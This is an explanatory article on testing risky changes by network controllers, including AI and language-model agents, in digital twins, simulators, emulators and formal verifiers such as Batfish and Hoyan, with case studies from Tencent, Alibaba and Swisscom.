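# Testing risky actions of AI controllers in digital twins and emulated networks before live deployment

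## Networks, automated controllers and the kinds of test environment

A network digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular communication network, kept up to date with data from that network. Operators use twins, simulators and racks of virtual routers to test changes before making them on the live network (also called the production network), which carries real users' traffic. Engineers tested changes on copies well before the current interest in AI, but the need has grown because software now proposes many changes itself and, in some networks, carries them out faster than a person could review them.

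### Networks and what controls them

A router receives data in small packets, reads the destination address on each one and sends it towards the next device. A route is a rule for which link to use for packets going to a given set of addresses. Routers learn most of their routes by exchanging messages with their neighbours. What a router announces, accepts or blocks depends on its configuration, a file of settings that can run to thousands of lines. In a mobile network, the last link, to the phone, is by radio. A cell is the area that one set of transmitting equipment serves, and a phone switches cells as its owner moves or as signals change.

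Engineers divide a network into a data plane, which carries packets, and a control plane, which determines where they should go. A fault in the control plane can cause traffic to fail to reach its destination even when every cable and device is healthy, so checking that the equipment is up is not enough to show that the network works. A copy of a network can also reproduce one plane well and the other badly.

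Traditionally, each router ran its own control plane. Software-defined networking separated control from forwarding and moved the decisions into central software (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026, *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*). This kind of software, called a controller, observes the network and changes its settings. An AI controller uses a learned model or a language model to choose the changes. Three kinds of controller are relevant here, and they differ most in how much time they leave for testing.

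A traffic-engineering controller decides which paths traffic takes between distant sites. *MirrorNet* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller for the network between Tencent's data centres, which carries tens of terabits per second. It polls the routers to learn which links are up and how many bytes have passed, and turns the counts into a traffic matrix, a table of the demand between every pair of sites. It then computes paths for each pair to reduce packet loss or the load on links, and reconfigures the routers where the new paths differ from the old. The cycle repeats about every five minutes and on demand, for instance after a failure. Even an unnecessary rerouting can disrupt traffic, since reprogramming the switches can cause about 100 milliseconds of packet loss. Tencent's algorithm is conventional optimisation, but a learned model could do the same job and would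 need the same testing.

Radio networks have much faster controllers. Open RAN, or O-RAN, is a way of building the radio access network (the cells and the equipment behind them) from different manufacturers' parts joined by open interfaces. Its control software, the RAN intelligent controller, hosts small applications, called xApps and rApps, that outside companies may write. *OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) reports that xApps work in loops of between 10 milliseconds and one second, while rApps work on timescales above a second. An xApp's developers typically have no access to the network it will act on. Because nobody owns both the application and the radio equipment, nobody can vouch for a command all the way from one to the other.

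The newest kind of controller is the language-model agent that writes configuration changes. An engineer might ask it, in ordinary words, to let a partner's server reach the customer database on a new port. The agent looks up the devices involved and drafts the lines to add to their configurations. Agents can also check changes that a person or another program has written. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at Cisco and the Swiss operator Swisscom, in which agents assess and test such changes and a human makes the final decision.

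### What makes an action risky

The first consideration is how far the harm can spread. Putting one small cell to sleep affects the phones around it, whereas a new set of paths from a traffic-engineering controller can affect every pair of sites at once. Partly for this reason, Tencent splits its network into several parallel networks, each with its own controller and share of the traffic, so engineers can upgrade them one at a time. Small edits can also have wide effects. *Agentic AI and NetDevOps* (Carofiglio, 2025) gives a demonstration in which a firewall rule has the wrong netmask, the part of an address rule that sets how many addresses it covers. Such an error can open a port to a whole block of unintended addresses or shut out the partner the rule was meant for.

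Actions also differ in how fully they can be undone. A command can wake a sleeping cell, but it can't restore calls that dropped while the cell was asleep. An engineer can usually restore an old configuration from a saved copy if the device still responds.

The third source of risk is that a change can remove the operator's means of reversing it. Operators often log in to their routers over the same network those routers make up, so they can lose access if a change withdraws the route to a router's management address or adds a filter that blocks the login. Unless the operator has a separate management link, someone then has to travel to the building. Such a change is worth testing even when it is one line long and everyone is sure of it, because some of the largest outages have begun with a routine change.

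### Four places to try a change

The test environment that needs the fewest resources is a formal model, which uses the configurations to calculate what the routes and filters would do with packets, without running any device. The best-known open-source tool is Batfish. It can cover every possible packet header in one pass instead of sampling, so it would find all the addresses that the bad netmask lets through. However, it does not model traffic, so it cannot show a link filling up, and Carofiglio notes that it does not support SRv6, a newer technique for steering packets through listed waypoints.

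A simulation imitates the behaviour of devices and traffic in software. According to *SIMAP* (Havel, Claise and colleagues, 2026), the most common type is discrete-event simulation, in which the program works through a series of events in time, such as a packet arriving or a link failing, and each event changes the state of some component. Simulators can show queues, delay and loss. They are limited because their developers write the code from scratch and include only the parts of a protocol they think critical, so a simulator will not reproduce a bug in a manufacturer's router.

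Emulation means running the devices' real software on virtual machines or containers joined by virtual links. Havel and colleagues say an emulation should ideally use the same software images as the real network, but they also allow generic software, which is less accurate. Using the same images is more useful for testing risky actions, because the manufacturer's own code exposes vendor-specific behaviour, the often undocumented ways in which one maker's device departs from the standard. Emulation does not reproduce the hardware. Real routers forward packets in dedicated chips, while a virtual router uses ordinary software and is much slower. Carofiglio cites a documented ceiling of 1.6 megabits per second in Cisco's emulator and attributes it mostly to the virtual devices, not to the tool that connects them.

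A physical laboratory, finally, is a smaller network of real equipment.

Auge and colleagues rate the four kinds of test environment for fidelity (how closely the copy's behaviour matches the live network's) and for scale. The table gives their ratings, with the last two columns condensed from their discussion and from Carofiglio's slides.

| Environment | Fidelity | Scale | What it costs | Main limit |
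|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal model | Low to medium | High | Little computing; expertise to pose the right query | Addressing and routing only; no traffic |
| Simulation | Medium | Medium | Programming and expertise | Code differs from the real devices'; needs a topology from elsewhere |
| Emulation | High | Low | Heavy computing; long set-up | Hardware behaviour missing |
| Physical laboratory | Highest | Lowest | Real equipment | Covers a small part of the network |

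These are relative judgements by people who build such tools, not measurements. Miao and colleagues emulate a wide-area network with hundreds of devices and links, which is hardly "low" scale for Tencent, which had used the system in daily work for more than two years. By contrast, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Network Digital Twin (NDT)*, consider cloning a network with virtual devices feasible for fairly small networks but unaffordable for larger ones, for which they recommend mathematical abstraction or learned models.

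A single fidelity rating is also inadequate, because fidelity has to be judged on the quantities that affect the decision. A formal model with "low to medium" fidelity may be better than a laboratory for checking whether any outsider can reach a database, since engineers in a laboratory test only the packets they thought to send. An emulation with perfect router software but no realistic traffic is nearly useless for predicting whether a link will overflow at eight in the evening, so Miao and colleagues insist that their copy include the controller and the traffic as well as the data plane.

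### What the word "twin" adds

Any of the software environments can represent a made-up network, whereas a twin represents an existing network and uses data from it. A twin is therefore not a fifth kind of environment, and it can combine more than one of the existing kinds. Aether's twin, for example, combines a formal model with simulation, and its design allows for emulation. All of these draw on one regularly updated record of the operator's network.

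Standards bodies agree that a digital twin must be linked to its physical network, but differ on how close the link must be. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, approved Recommendation Y.3090, *Digital twin network* (2022), in February 2022 and lists it as in force. The Recommendation defines a digital twin network as "a virtual representation of a physical network" that is useful for analysing, diagnosing, emulating and controlling the physical one, with a "real-time interactive mapping" between the two. A companion Recommendation, also called *Digital twin network* (2023), sets out capability levels for twins and ways to evaluate them.

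The definition by Zhou and colleagues comes from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), which does longer-term research alongside the Internet's main standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They define a network digital twin as a digital representation whose physical counterpart is a data network. They explain that it usually differs from a plain digital model because data flows both ways, with measurements coming in from the network and control data able to go back out. They also call for a real-time mapping, but say real-time interaction is not always mandatory, for example when someone uses the twin as an isolated simulation platform to assess a configuration change. Their document records the consensus of a research group and is not a candidate for any level of Internet standard. The group's final call for comments closed in January 2026 with no opposition, according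 to the IRTF's *Shepherd writeup*, and the text was still a draft that October.

The IETF's own document, by Havel and colleagues, is mainly about maps of networks and services. It adopts the IRTF's definition of a twin and adds that a twin is broader than an emulation, which may be one of its components. The document is informational, not a standard, and by November 2026 it had reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication. One of its few binding requirements, directly relevant to automated control, is that a system must keep simulated state clearly separate from real state so that no person or program mistakes a hypothetical network for the real one.

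A copy built from last night's configurations and not updated since would probably not qualify as a twin under the ITU's definition, but it can under the IRTF's. The looser usage is more common among systems that test actions, so the label alone is little guide to how current a copy is.

### One action, from proposal to watching

A small cell on a shopping street might have four phones connected late in the evening. The cell adds capacity at busy hours, and neighbouring cells also cover the street. Switching it off would save power.

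An xApp proposes the action, and its rule may be very cautious. For example, a baseline in *Maximising Energy Efficiency in Large-Scale Open RAN* (2025) puts a small cell to sleep only when no phone is attached to it. Other designs use thresholds, as in *A Unified E2E Energy Efficiency Testing Framework for Open RAN* (2026), where an rApp monitors the wider network and sets the levels at which an xApp should switch cells off to save energy or back on to protect service.

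The next step is the test, which *ONDT* (2026) places between offline analysis of recorded data and deployment on the live network. The model that Zhang and colleagues use predicts no change if the cell is empty. With the four phones attached, it moves their traffic to the least-loaded neighbour. It then multiplies that traffic by a factor, because phones with a weaker signal must use slower, more robust encoding and so take up more of the neighbour's capacity. It also lowers their predicted signal quality by a fixed margin. As an invented example, if the neighbour is at 55% of its capacity, the four phones would add 10 percentage points at their old signal quality, and the factor is 1.5, then the predicted load is 55 + 1.5 × 10 = 70%. A formula like this takes almost no time to compute, whereas a full simulation run takes minutes, which is too slow because the xApp has at most a second.

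The admission gate is the step that allows or refuses the action based on the test result. The operator has to give the gate a limit, because a twin's prediction of what an action will do doesn't determine whether to permit it. Zhang and colleagues call the acceptable outcomes the safe region, for example every phone above a minimum signal quality and every cell below a maximum load. If the maximum load here is 80%, the gate admits the action.

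Deployment means sending the command to the base station, and watching means comparing the results with the test's predictions and waking the cell if service suffers. In the energy-efficiency framework's test, users' throughput was essentially unaffected when cells slept at low load. The 2025 study found only small dips, at times when demand had fallen anyway. Both ran on emulated radio networks, the latter for two hours, so they show that the action is usually harmless but provide little evidence about sudden surges in demand, such as when a concert ends ten minutes after the cell goes to sleep.

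On such an evening the neighbour's load might climb to 95% and calls might fail. The gate would then have made a false approval, meaning that it let an unsafe action through. Suppose instead that the factor in the formula was too pessimistic, and the prediction came out at 85% when the true load would have been 65%. The gate would block a safe action, which is a false refusal, and the operator would pay for a night's electricity it did not need. A gate can avoid every false approval by refusing everything, so the two error rates should be judged together. False refusals are harder to count. A false approval shows up in later measurements if someone is monitoring them, but a refused action never runs, so the live network has no record of what it would have done.

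A change to a router's configuration goes through the same sequence more slowly. In the process that Auge and colleagues treat as typical, engineers record the purpose of the change, assess its impact and write a test plan, which a review board approves. They then build and test the change, and the board meets again before deployment. In a presentation of the product meant to shorten this process, Carofiglio says it takes three weeks or more.

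## Copying the live network into the twin and keeping the copy current

A test on a twin starts from facts about the live network, such as the load on a neighbouring cell or the lines already in a router's configuration. If those facts are missing, old or wrong, the result may not apply to the live network. Collecting them can be harder than building the model that uses them. At Swisscom, a master's student and one colleague built a twin of the radio network that predicts energy savings better than any earlier tool the operator had, according to TelecomTV's *Why Swisscom's CTIO is focused on data model development* (2026). The company's technology chief still made a unified data platform his top priority, because engineers need to query the current state of the network in seconds.

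### What to collect

A twin for testing changes draws on up to four kinds of data: the topology (the devices and the links between them), the devices' configurations, the routing state (the routes each router is currently using) and the traffic demand between each pair of places. An emulated router works out its own routes once it has its configuration and neighbours, so the recorded routing state serves mostly as a check on those routes. A twin that only tests firewall rules doesn't need traffic data.

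No single method gathers all of this. According to an Internet-Draft on data collection, Zhou (2026), a twin can read hardware status infrequently but must receive link fault reports almost immediately. Port counters are easy to read, but a traffic matrix requires complex measurement. Collecting everything would also use processor time, memory and bandwidth on the live network, so the draft recommends collecting only what the application needs, at intervals ranging from minutes to milliseconds.

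All the models in a twin should then read from one repository, which Zhou and colleagues call the single source of truth. They also warn that synchronising this data gives attackers more targets, because a leak could expose details of the whole network.

### One format, and a change on a copy

Routers from different manufacturers use different commands for the same setting, so a program can't compare the collected files directly. Aether, the system from Cisco and Swisscom, uses adapters to fetch data from the devices, the operator's management software or analysis tools such as Batfish. The adapters clean the data and convert it into objects based on OpenConfig, a manufacturer-neutral standard for describing configurations and state. Another program then links the objects into a graph stored in a database. The graph's bottom layer contains the devices, and separate layers above it contain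 interfaces, routing, access lists (rules about which packets may pass) and performance measurements. Aether builds only the layers that a test needs and keeps the raw input in case a later test needs more.

A common format introduces its own errors. OpenConfig can record the same fact in several places, and Auge and colleagues found that the language-model agent querying the graph often looked in an empty one and did not try the others.

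To test a change, Aether copies a snapshot and applies the change to the copy. Batfish interprets the new device configurations and calculates the routes the routers would choose, and Aether adds the results to the copy. Tests can then compare the two versions, for example by listing every pair of addresses that could communicate before the change but can't afterwards. The original snapshot stays as it was, so engineers can test several candidate changes from the same starting point.

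*Darpan* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) applies the same principle to a twin of cloud and edge computers. Each candidate runs with its own clock, event log and state, so that differences in the results come from the candidates and not from the order in which they ran. Only observations from the real system may update the twin's models, because otherwise the twin would gradually start learning from its own predictions.

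### Recording and replaying Tencent's network

MirrorNet, Tencent's emulated twin, has to reproduce a network that its controller changes every few minutes. Engineers also use MirrorNet to investigate past failures, so it needs the network's state at any given second, even from long ago.

MirrorNet saves a complete snapshot every hour and logs each change in between as an event. The events take up only 10 MB a month because little changes from one second to the next. An average tunnel, the preset path along which the controller sends traffic between sites, changes once a day. An average link changes its capacity about three times a day, and the list of nodes changes about once a year. Saving everything every second would produce about 16 MB a second, or roughly 1,300 GB a day, for just one of Tencent's parallel networks. Tunnels would account for 97.7% of that data, and almost every second's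 record would repeat the one before.

To rebuild the network as it was at 14:37:20, MirrorNet loads the 14:00 snapshot and applies the logged events in timestamp order. Order matters because if a tunnel moved to a path through site D at 14:10 and to one through site E at 14:11, a program that applied both events at once could leave the tunnel on the path through D. Rebuilding takes about 0.7 seconds with fewer than 100 events and more than ten seconds with 10,000, so the snapshots should not be too far apart.

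Some events never reach the log because of software bugs or congestion. To catch missed events, the system regularly takes extra snapshots and compares them with its reconstruction. It deletes an extra snapshot if the two match, and otherwise uses it as the starting point for later reconstructions so that the missed event does not distort them.

The data must also go into the emulated network in the right order. MirrorNet first creates the nodes and links, then sets their attributes, such as capacity, lays the tunnels, adds traffic, and finally injects events such as link failures. Traffic added before the tunnels would take different paths than it does in the live network. If a link failed before it carried any traffic, the controller would have nothing to reroute and the failure would look harmless. Some tasks can skip a step. For example, checking that sites can reach each other doesn't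 require traffic.

Several tunnels often join the same two sites, so they need particular care. Miao and colleagues give an example with three tunnels of 100, 500 and 800 gigabits per second. If the emulator assigned the recorded traffic to them at random, the loads on the links would be wrong even though the totals between the sites were right. MirrorNet therefore matches each live tunnel with one emulated tunnel by its endpoints, path and service level.

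#### Traffic as numbers

MirrorNet runs a copy of the live controller and gives it recorded traffic values from a database. The controller reads these values as though it had measured them, computes paths and reconfigures the virtual routers. MirrorNet doesn't send the recorded traffic through those routers because they can handle only on the order of megabits per second, while a live tunnel may carry hundreds of gigabits per second.

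This simplification is sensible for testing traffic engineering, since the controller uses traffic totals rather than individual packets, but it limits what the twin can predict. MirrorNet can show that a new setting would put 600 gigabits per second on a 500-gigabit link, but not how long packets would wait in a queue. Miao and colleagues leave out queuing delay on the grounds that it doesn't trigger the controller. MirrorNet can rebuild the topology and tunnels to the second, but its traffic data typically has a resolution of minutes, so a ten-second surge would mostly be averaged out.

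Replaying real packets is practical in smaller networks. The twin in *A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network* (2025) fetches files of captured packets from the physical network and plays them back. It lags the live network by the length of one capture plus the file transfer time, so with 60-second captures it would always be more than a minute behind.

Working with numbers also allows replay to run faster than real time. Tencent's engineers can take traffic figures recorded every five minutes and supply them every 30 seconds, replaying six hours in 36 minutes. The controller must still finish computing and installing its paths before the next event arrives, which limits the replay speed.

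#### What replay found

One failure shows the value of copying the controller along with the network. A link that normally carried 1,000 gigabits per second dropped to 500 while its tunnels needed 600. The controller should have moved the excess to other links, but it wrongly calculated that they had no room, and the network kept losing 100 gigabits per second. Engineers had no detailed logs and could not recreate the conditions. They later used MirrorNet to rebuild the state just before the failure, inject the fault and run it repeatedly. They traced the error to a programmer's attempt to save memory in the path calculation, which had let some values overwrite others. A test with perfect routers and a generic path algorithm would have missed this bug, because it was in Tencent's own software.

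Tencent also uses MirrorNet to tune the threshold for how unequal the load on different paths must be before its controller moves traffic. If the threshold is too low, the controller reroutes traffic for trivial gains and loses packets each time. Engineers used to tune it by trial and error on part of the live network, which took six rounds and could last months. Now they search for the value in emulation and update the live network once. Of the controller's thousands of daily reroutings, 95% had been unnecessary compared with the best thresholds. These also differed between the parallel networks, which had previously all used the same ones.

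In emulation, the engineers redistributed capacity among the links without adding any. With any single link down at evening peak, the new layout could carry 1.4 times the normal demand without losing traffic. The old layout could carry only 0.4 times the normal demand under the same conditions, so it could have lost traffic if one link failed on an ordinary evening.

Nearly all the network changes that engineers tested in MirrorNet then passed a limited trial before full deployment. The comparison was with changes that engineers had prepared from experience, so it shows that testing on this twin is better than not testing on it, but gives little evidence about whether a simpler model would have caught the same faults. Tencent's circumstances also favour this approach, because the company owns both the network and the controller, and each parallel network has only tens of routers, which MirrorNet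 can set up in about 12 seconds.

### When the network changes during a test

Taking a snapshot doesn't freeze the live network. While a test runs, links fail, controllers move tunnels and other engineers make changes of their own. Miao and colleagues found that half of all events came within 100 seconds of the previous one. Suppose that events arrive at random at a constant rate, so that the gaps between them follow an exponential distribution. The chance of getting through any 100 seconds without an event is then one half, and a 400-second test has to get through four such periods in a row:

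(1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%.

On average, 2.8 events would occur during the test. The test's length is realistic, since Aether's runs on two past incidents from an internet provider averaged 395 and 414 seconds.

The exponential assumption is rough. It implies that 0.7% of events would come within one second of the previous one, but at Tencent 10% did. The events evidently come in bursts, perhaps because one failed link makes the controller move many tunnels. Bursts tend to leave longer quiet periods between them, so the chance of an undisturbed test is probably higher than 6%.

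More importantly, most events will not affect the change under test. Restarting the test after every event would take 16 attempts on average to approve one change, and about 36 minutes in total, even though most attempts would end early. If only one event in 50 affected something the test relied on (an invented figure), the expected number of relevant events would fall from 2.8 to about 0.055, and the chance of a valid result would be about 95%. The proportion depends on the action. An access rule on one router relies on a few devices, whereas a new setting for a traffic-engineering controller relies on every link it manages.

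Aether sorts relevant events from irrelevant ones with a method from Git, the tool programmers use to combine their edits. The main branch is a series of numbered snapshots of the live network. Each proposed change gets a side branch that starts from the latest snapshot. For every device and layer, Aether computes a hash, a short code that changes whenever the data change. When a proposed change has passed its tests, Aether compares hashes to check whether the main branch has changed in the same layer. If not, the proposed change can go ahead. Otherwise, Aether applies it to the newer snapshot and tests it again, along with any layers that depend on the affected one.

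The second test is necessary because two changes can be safe separately and harmful together. For example, suppose a site has two links, and one engineer tests removing the first while another tests removing the second, both on a snapshot in which both links work. Both tests pass, but making both changes would cut off the site. Auge and colleagues do not report how often changes need retesting in practice, which would determine whether the method is fast enough for a network with many automated controllers.

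A final check just before execution takes much less time. Darpan compares the chosen action with the latest state of the real system. In trials where the state had changed, it took about 2 milliseconds on average from capturing the state to rejecting the outdated action. The check confirms only that the action is still possible, for instance that the target computer is running and has spare capacity. It doesn't repeat the prediction, so it would let through an action that is still possible but has become unwise.

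Comparing snapshots works for detecting changes in configurations and links. Traffic differs between any two snapshots, so a load prediction needs either a safety margin or a statistical test of whether the twin still matches current measurements.

Companies that sell twins use a simpler method, which is to take a new snapshot. Forward Networks, whose twin is a formal model, collects data regularly and lets customers trigger a snapshot just before deploying a change. Its co-founder Nikhil Handigol told TechRadar, in *Every other industry running mission critical infrastructure solved this problem years ago*, that "a proof is only as good as its inputs". A new snapshot shortens the period in which something can go wrong, provided the operator repeats the test on it. But collecting the data also takes time. Forward gives no single figure because the time depends on the number of devices, the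 size of their forwarding tables and the operator's login servers.

### Fresh data can be wrong

Even a minute-old snapshot may be missing devices that the collector failed to reach. Documentation from IP Fabric, another maker of such tools, explains how to add these devices to an existing snapshot, but their data then comes from a later moment than the rest. Collection can also stop completely. In *snapshot processing failure* (2026), a post on Forward's user forum, a customer describes two days without the scheduled daily snapshot because every device had timed out. An admission gate that did not check the age of its data would have kept approving changes against the old copy.

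Errors in data that looks complete are more dangerous. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examined the reports on all major outages over five years in one large cloud company's wide-area network. Incorrect input to the controller was the most common cause, responsible for more than a third of the outages. In one case, an update introduced a bug that stopped the software that assembles the topology from waiting for every router to reply. The resulting map lacked about a third of the available capacity. The controller fitted as much traffic as it could into what remained, and the network became congested. The existing safety checks rejected only maps that were empty or had an empty region.

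Krentsel and colleagues note that the paths were the best possible for the topology the controller received, so testing them on a twin with the same topology would have confirmed the controller's decision. A twin protects against bad input only if some of its data reaches it independently of the controller's input.

CrossCheck detects bad input data by comparing a network's many measurements of the same traffic. The bytes that leave one end of a link should match those that arrive at the other, and the reported demand, traced along the routers' forwarding tables, should add up to the load on every link. A faulty counter causes a mismatch in one place, while an error in the reported demand causes mismatches along entire paths. CrossCheck ran beside a live network for four weeks, caught the one known case of bad input and raised no false alarms. In simulation it detected every error in demand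 of 5% or more, and it raised no false alarms even with 30% of the measurements missing or corrupted. CrossCheck was designed to protect controllers, but the same comparison could screen a twin's data before a test.

### Networks too irregular to copy

Ivan Pepelnjak, who writes the networking blog ipSpace.net, doubts that most operators should try to copy their networks. In *Network Digital Twins Work Best in PowerPoint*, he argues that a well-ordered network, in which every device has a defined role, doesn't need a twin because a small lab with one example of each role is enough. Most networks, however, have grown over decades and are full of exceptions. A sample that leaves out one oddly configured router will miss the fault that the router causes, and an engineer who tries to include every variation may end up copying the whole network. Pepelnjak advises operators to standardise their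 configurations first and then build a test network from the design. He also asks whether the people who want a twin have written any tests to run on it.

An internet exchange point, where many networks connect to swap traffic, is a good example of an orderly network because its own equipment is fairly uniform. Caiazzi describes an emulated twin that rebuilds an exchange from three inputs, including a list of the connected members and the configuration of the servers that pass routes between them. Operators can use the twin to check a new member before it joins the live exchange.

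Pepelnjak's argument is strongest against emulating part of a network, where someone has to choose which devices to include. It is weaker against formal models, which need few enough resources to cover every device. Handigol stresses that Forward's model includes the configuration and state of every device, even the unusual ones. The model's accuracy depends on how well the software interprets each manufacturer's settings, and Forward checks this interpretation against real hardware in its laboratory.

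An accurate copy is also more valuable when the live network is irregular. Tencent's parallel networks were supposed to be alike, but a procedure that had worked on three of them caused traffic loss on the fourth because one router was misconfigured. A lab network built from the design would not have contained that error.

Standardising is worthwhile in any case, and software can help maintain it. Help Net Security's *Blue Planet helps service providers reduce risk with unified network change governance* (2026) describes a product from the network software company Blue Planet that looks for devices whose settings have departed from the operator's policy. The industry calls such departures configuration drift. This is a different problem from a twin falling behind its network, because a twin can exactly match a router that is badly configured.

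## Checking an action by calculation: verification and performance prediction

Once a twin holds a copy of the network with the proposed change applied, the least resource-intensive way to predict the copy's behavior is to calculate it. Formal verification calculates which packets could reach which places. Performance prediction estimates link load, packet delay and packet loss.

### From configurations to forwarding tables

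Batfish, the open-source verifier that Aether uses, began as a research project and now checks networks at many large companies. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) explains that Batfish first translates each router's configuration from the manufacturer's command language into a common format. It then simulates the exchange of routes. Each simulated router announces its routes to its neighbours, applies its policies to the routes it receives and keeps the best ones, until no router changes its choice. The result is a forwarding table for each router, which gives the outgoing link for each block of addresses.

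Batfish also needs data on which links are up and which routes other networks are announcing through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes. Filters can affect this exchange too, because two routers exchange BGP routes over an ordinary connection. A new filter that blocks the connection would stop the exchange and could change the path of traffic far from the filter.

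On a laptop, Batfish can read the configurations of a data centre with 2,735 devices, work out nearly 16 million routes and answer 100 questions about reachability in five minutes. It can also catch mistakes that involve several routers. One engineer expected to edit two devices to change how a network connected to its internet provider. Repeated tests in Batfish showed that ten needed editing, because the devices' routing policies interacted.

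Much larger networks are still hard to verify. *S2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier verifiers can't handle more than 10,000 switches or a billion routes, and presents a verifier that spreads the work over several machines. *Towards Intelligent Network Configuration Management with LLMs* (Ding) reports that verifying a large cloud takes more than four hours. That cloud's configurations change hourly, so the result would be out of date before verification finished.

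### Reasoning about every packet at once

A verifier can't test every possible packet, because the header fields that filters usually examine (two addresses, two port numbers and the protocol) take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) instead treats a header as a row of bits and calculates with whole sets of headers. It writes a set as a pattern of 0, 1 and x, where x stands for either value. The packets that pass a filter are those that match both the incoming pattern and the filter's pattern.

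Suppose a header has only four bits, of which the first two give the destination and the last two the service. All 16 possible packets arrive at a filter that admits only destination 10:

xxxx ∩ 10xx = 10xx

A second filter admits only services whose last bit is 1:

10xx ∩ xxx1 = 10x1

Two packets, 1001 and 1011, get through both filters. If the second filter admitted only destinations beginning with 0, one comparison would prove that nothing can pass both, because no packet can start with both a 1 and a 0.

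Some devices also rewrite headers, so Kazemian and colleagues represent each device as a function that turns one set of packets into another. Applying the functions in order along a path gives the packets that arrive at the far end. The method took less than ten minutes to find 26 loops in Stanford University's backbone network. In a loop, packets return to a router they have already passed.

Batfish does the same kind of calculation but stores the sets more compactly. Brown and colleagues give an example in which a router splits traffic for one block of addresses between two links, and a filter on one of the links admits only SSH, a protocol for remote login. Web traffic to those addresses is delivered or dropped depending on which link the router picks. The set calculation follows both links, whereas a few test packets might all take the unfiltered one.

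### Comparing the network before and after

Few operators have a complete list of what should be able to reach what, but differential checking, the before-and-after comparison that Aether makes, needs only a description of the intended change. If B is the set of packets that get through before the change and A is the set that get through after it, the change blocks the packets in B − A and newly admits those in A − B. The gate approves the change only if both sets match what the engineer asked for.

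For example, suppose an AI agent has to stop an office's Wi-Fi users from reaching a group of databases. The office's servers have the addresses 10.0.5.0 to 10.0.5.255, and the databases have the first 16 of them. Only the last eight bits differ between servers, so the databases are 0000xxxx. The agent gets the netmask wrong and blocks the first 32 addresses. Wi-Fi users could reach every server before, so the comparison gives:

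| | Pattern | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Actual block (B − A) | 000xxxxx | 10.0.5.0 to 10.0.5.31 |
| Intended block | 0000xxxx | 10.0.5.0 to 10.0.5.15 |
| Mistaken block (first row minus second) | 0001xxxx | 10.0.5.16 to 10.0.5.31 |

The verifier subtracts a pattern by keeping only the packets that differ from it in at least one fixed bit. Here they can differ only in the fourth bit. If the payroll server is at 10.0.5.20, which ends in 00010100, Wi-Fi users would lose access to payroll. The rule would have passed a test that checked only whether the databases were unreachable.

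Comparing reachability is not enough for many changes. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 types of change on the network between Alibaba Cloud's data centres, and nine of them need checks beyond reachability. For example, upgrading a router's software should leave every route unchanged, while steering traffic should move certain flows from one path to another without overloading any link. Alibaba's engineers write these expectations in purpose-built languages, and the company's verifier, Hoyan, checks them automatically.

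A comparison can't reveal a fault that was there all along, since the fault appears on both sides.

### What a proof covers

A proof that no packet from the Wi-Fi can reach the databases covers every possible header, but only for one set of configurations, link states and outside routes. An operator with 1,000 links who wants the same guarantee with any two links down has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to consider. At five minutes each, checking them one after another would take almost five years. Some verifiers avoid checking each pair separately by describing all the failures in a single logical formula, but the formulas become enormous. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that one such tool could not finish within 24 hours on less than a tenth of Alibaba's network.

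Some configurations also have more than one stable outcome. Ye and colleagues describe a rule that was supposed to send traffic for one block of addresses through a neighbouring router, C. The rule worked if C's route arrived first. If a competing route from router D arrived first, the receiving router dropped C's route before the rule could apply, and traffic kept going through D. Batfish calculates one outcome, which may not be the one that occurs on the live network. Hoyan represents the possible arrival orders in small formulas, and if these have more than one solution, the outcome is ambiguous.

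The question put to the verifier can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B" could mean that every host in A must reach every host in B, or only that some host must. A question that is too broad causes false refusals. For example, a healthy web service would fail a test on all possible packets, because the network rightly drops those with forged source addresses. Batfish therefore limits its default search to plausible addresses and locations. This makes its default answers more useful, but they don't cover every packet.

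### Errors in the verifiers

The largest assumption is that the verifier interprets a configuration as the router would. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann et al., 2021) tested this by automatically generating valid configurations, running each one in a verifier and on virtual routers with real Cisco or Juniper software, and comparing the routing tables. It found 62 bugs in three verifiers, 29 of them in Batfish, and the developers confirmed 59. Ten of the 62 bugs caused a crash, while the other 52 silently produced wrong results.

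One of the Batfish bugs could have led to a false approval. In Birkner and colleagues' example, a zone with critical equipment must be unreachable from all other zones, but the filter at the edge of zone 10 is missing. The router there has an old command to announce a summary of a very large block of addresses. In Batfish's model, this command also made the router discard traffic to that block, so Batfish reported the critical zone as isolated. A real router would have delivered the traffic. Another bug could make a router appear free of traffic, and so safe to restart, while it was still in use.

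Every bug depended on only one or two configuration features. The count is from 2021, when some developers were already using Metha's examples to fix their tools, so it does not measure how many bugs Batfish has today.

Brown and colleagues found that most such errors came from situations that manufacturers don't document, such as what a router does with incoming routes when its configuration names a policy that doesn't exist. Differences between versions of router software, which engineers commonly blame, were rarely the cause. By 2019 they were recreating these undocumented situations in small emulated networks, and they now compare Batfish's results with the recorded behaviour every day. They say that this has greatly reduced errors but does not guarantee that the model matches reality.

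They also argue that even a model with bugs can find serious faults, and Batfish's early results support this. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* reports many violations in the configurations of two university networks, most of which the operators confirmed as errors. This is a good reason to use a verifier to look for faults, but a weaker reason to use one to decide which actions to admit, because the most harmful mistakes there are the faults it misses.

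### Correcting the model against the live network

Alibaba began building Hoyan in 2017. Its early accuracy was below 60% for 79% of address blocks because it did not account for differences between vendors' routers. For example, one manufacturer's command for removing private network numbers from a route removes all of them, while another's stops at the first public number. One such difference can make the results wrong for many routers, because each passes its routes on to others. Accuracy approached 100% after engineers found and modelled on the order of ten vendor-specific behaviours.

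Hoyan now calculates the current network's routes and link loads every day and compares them with measurements. Yuan and colleagues report that their improved checks uncovered 16 more vendor-specific behaviours. The live network is a more relevant test than a laboratory because it uses the operator's own configurations, but the comparison can only correct the model for behaviour that the network already shows. The model's past accuracy therefore provides little assurance if an AI controller uses a command that is new to that network.

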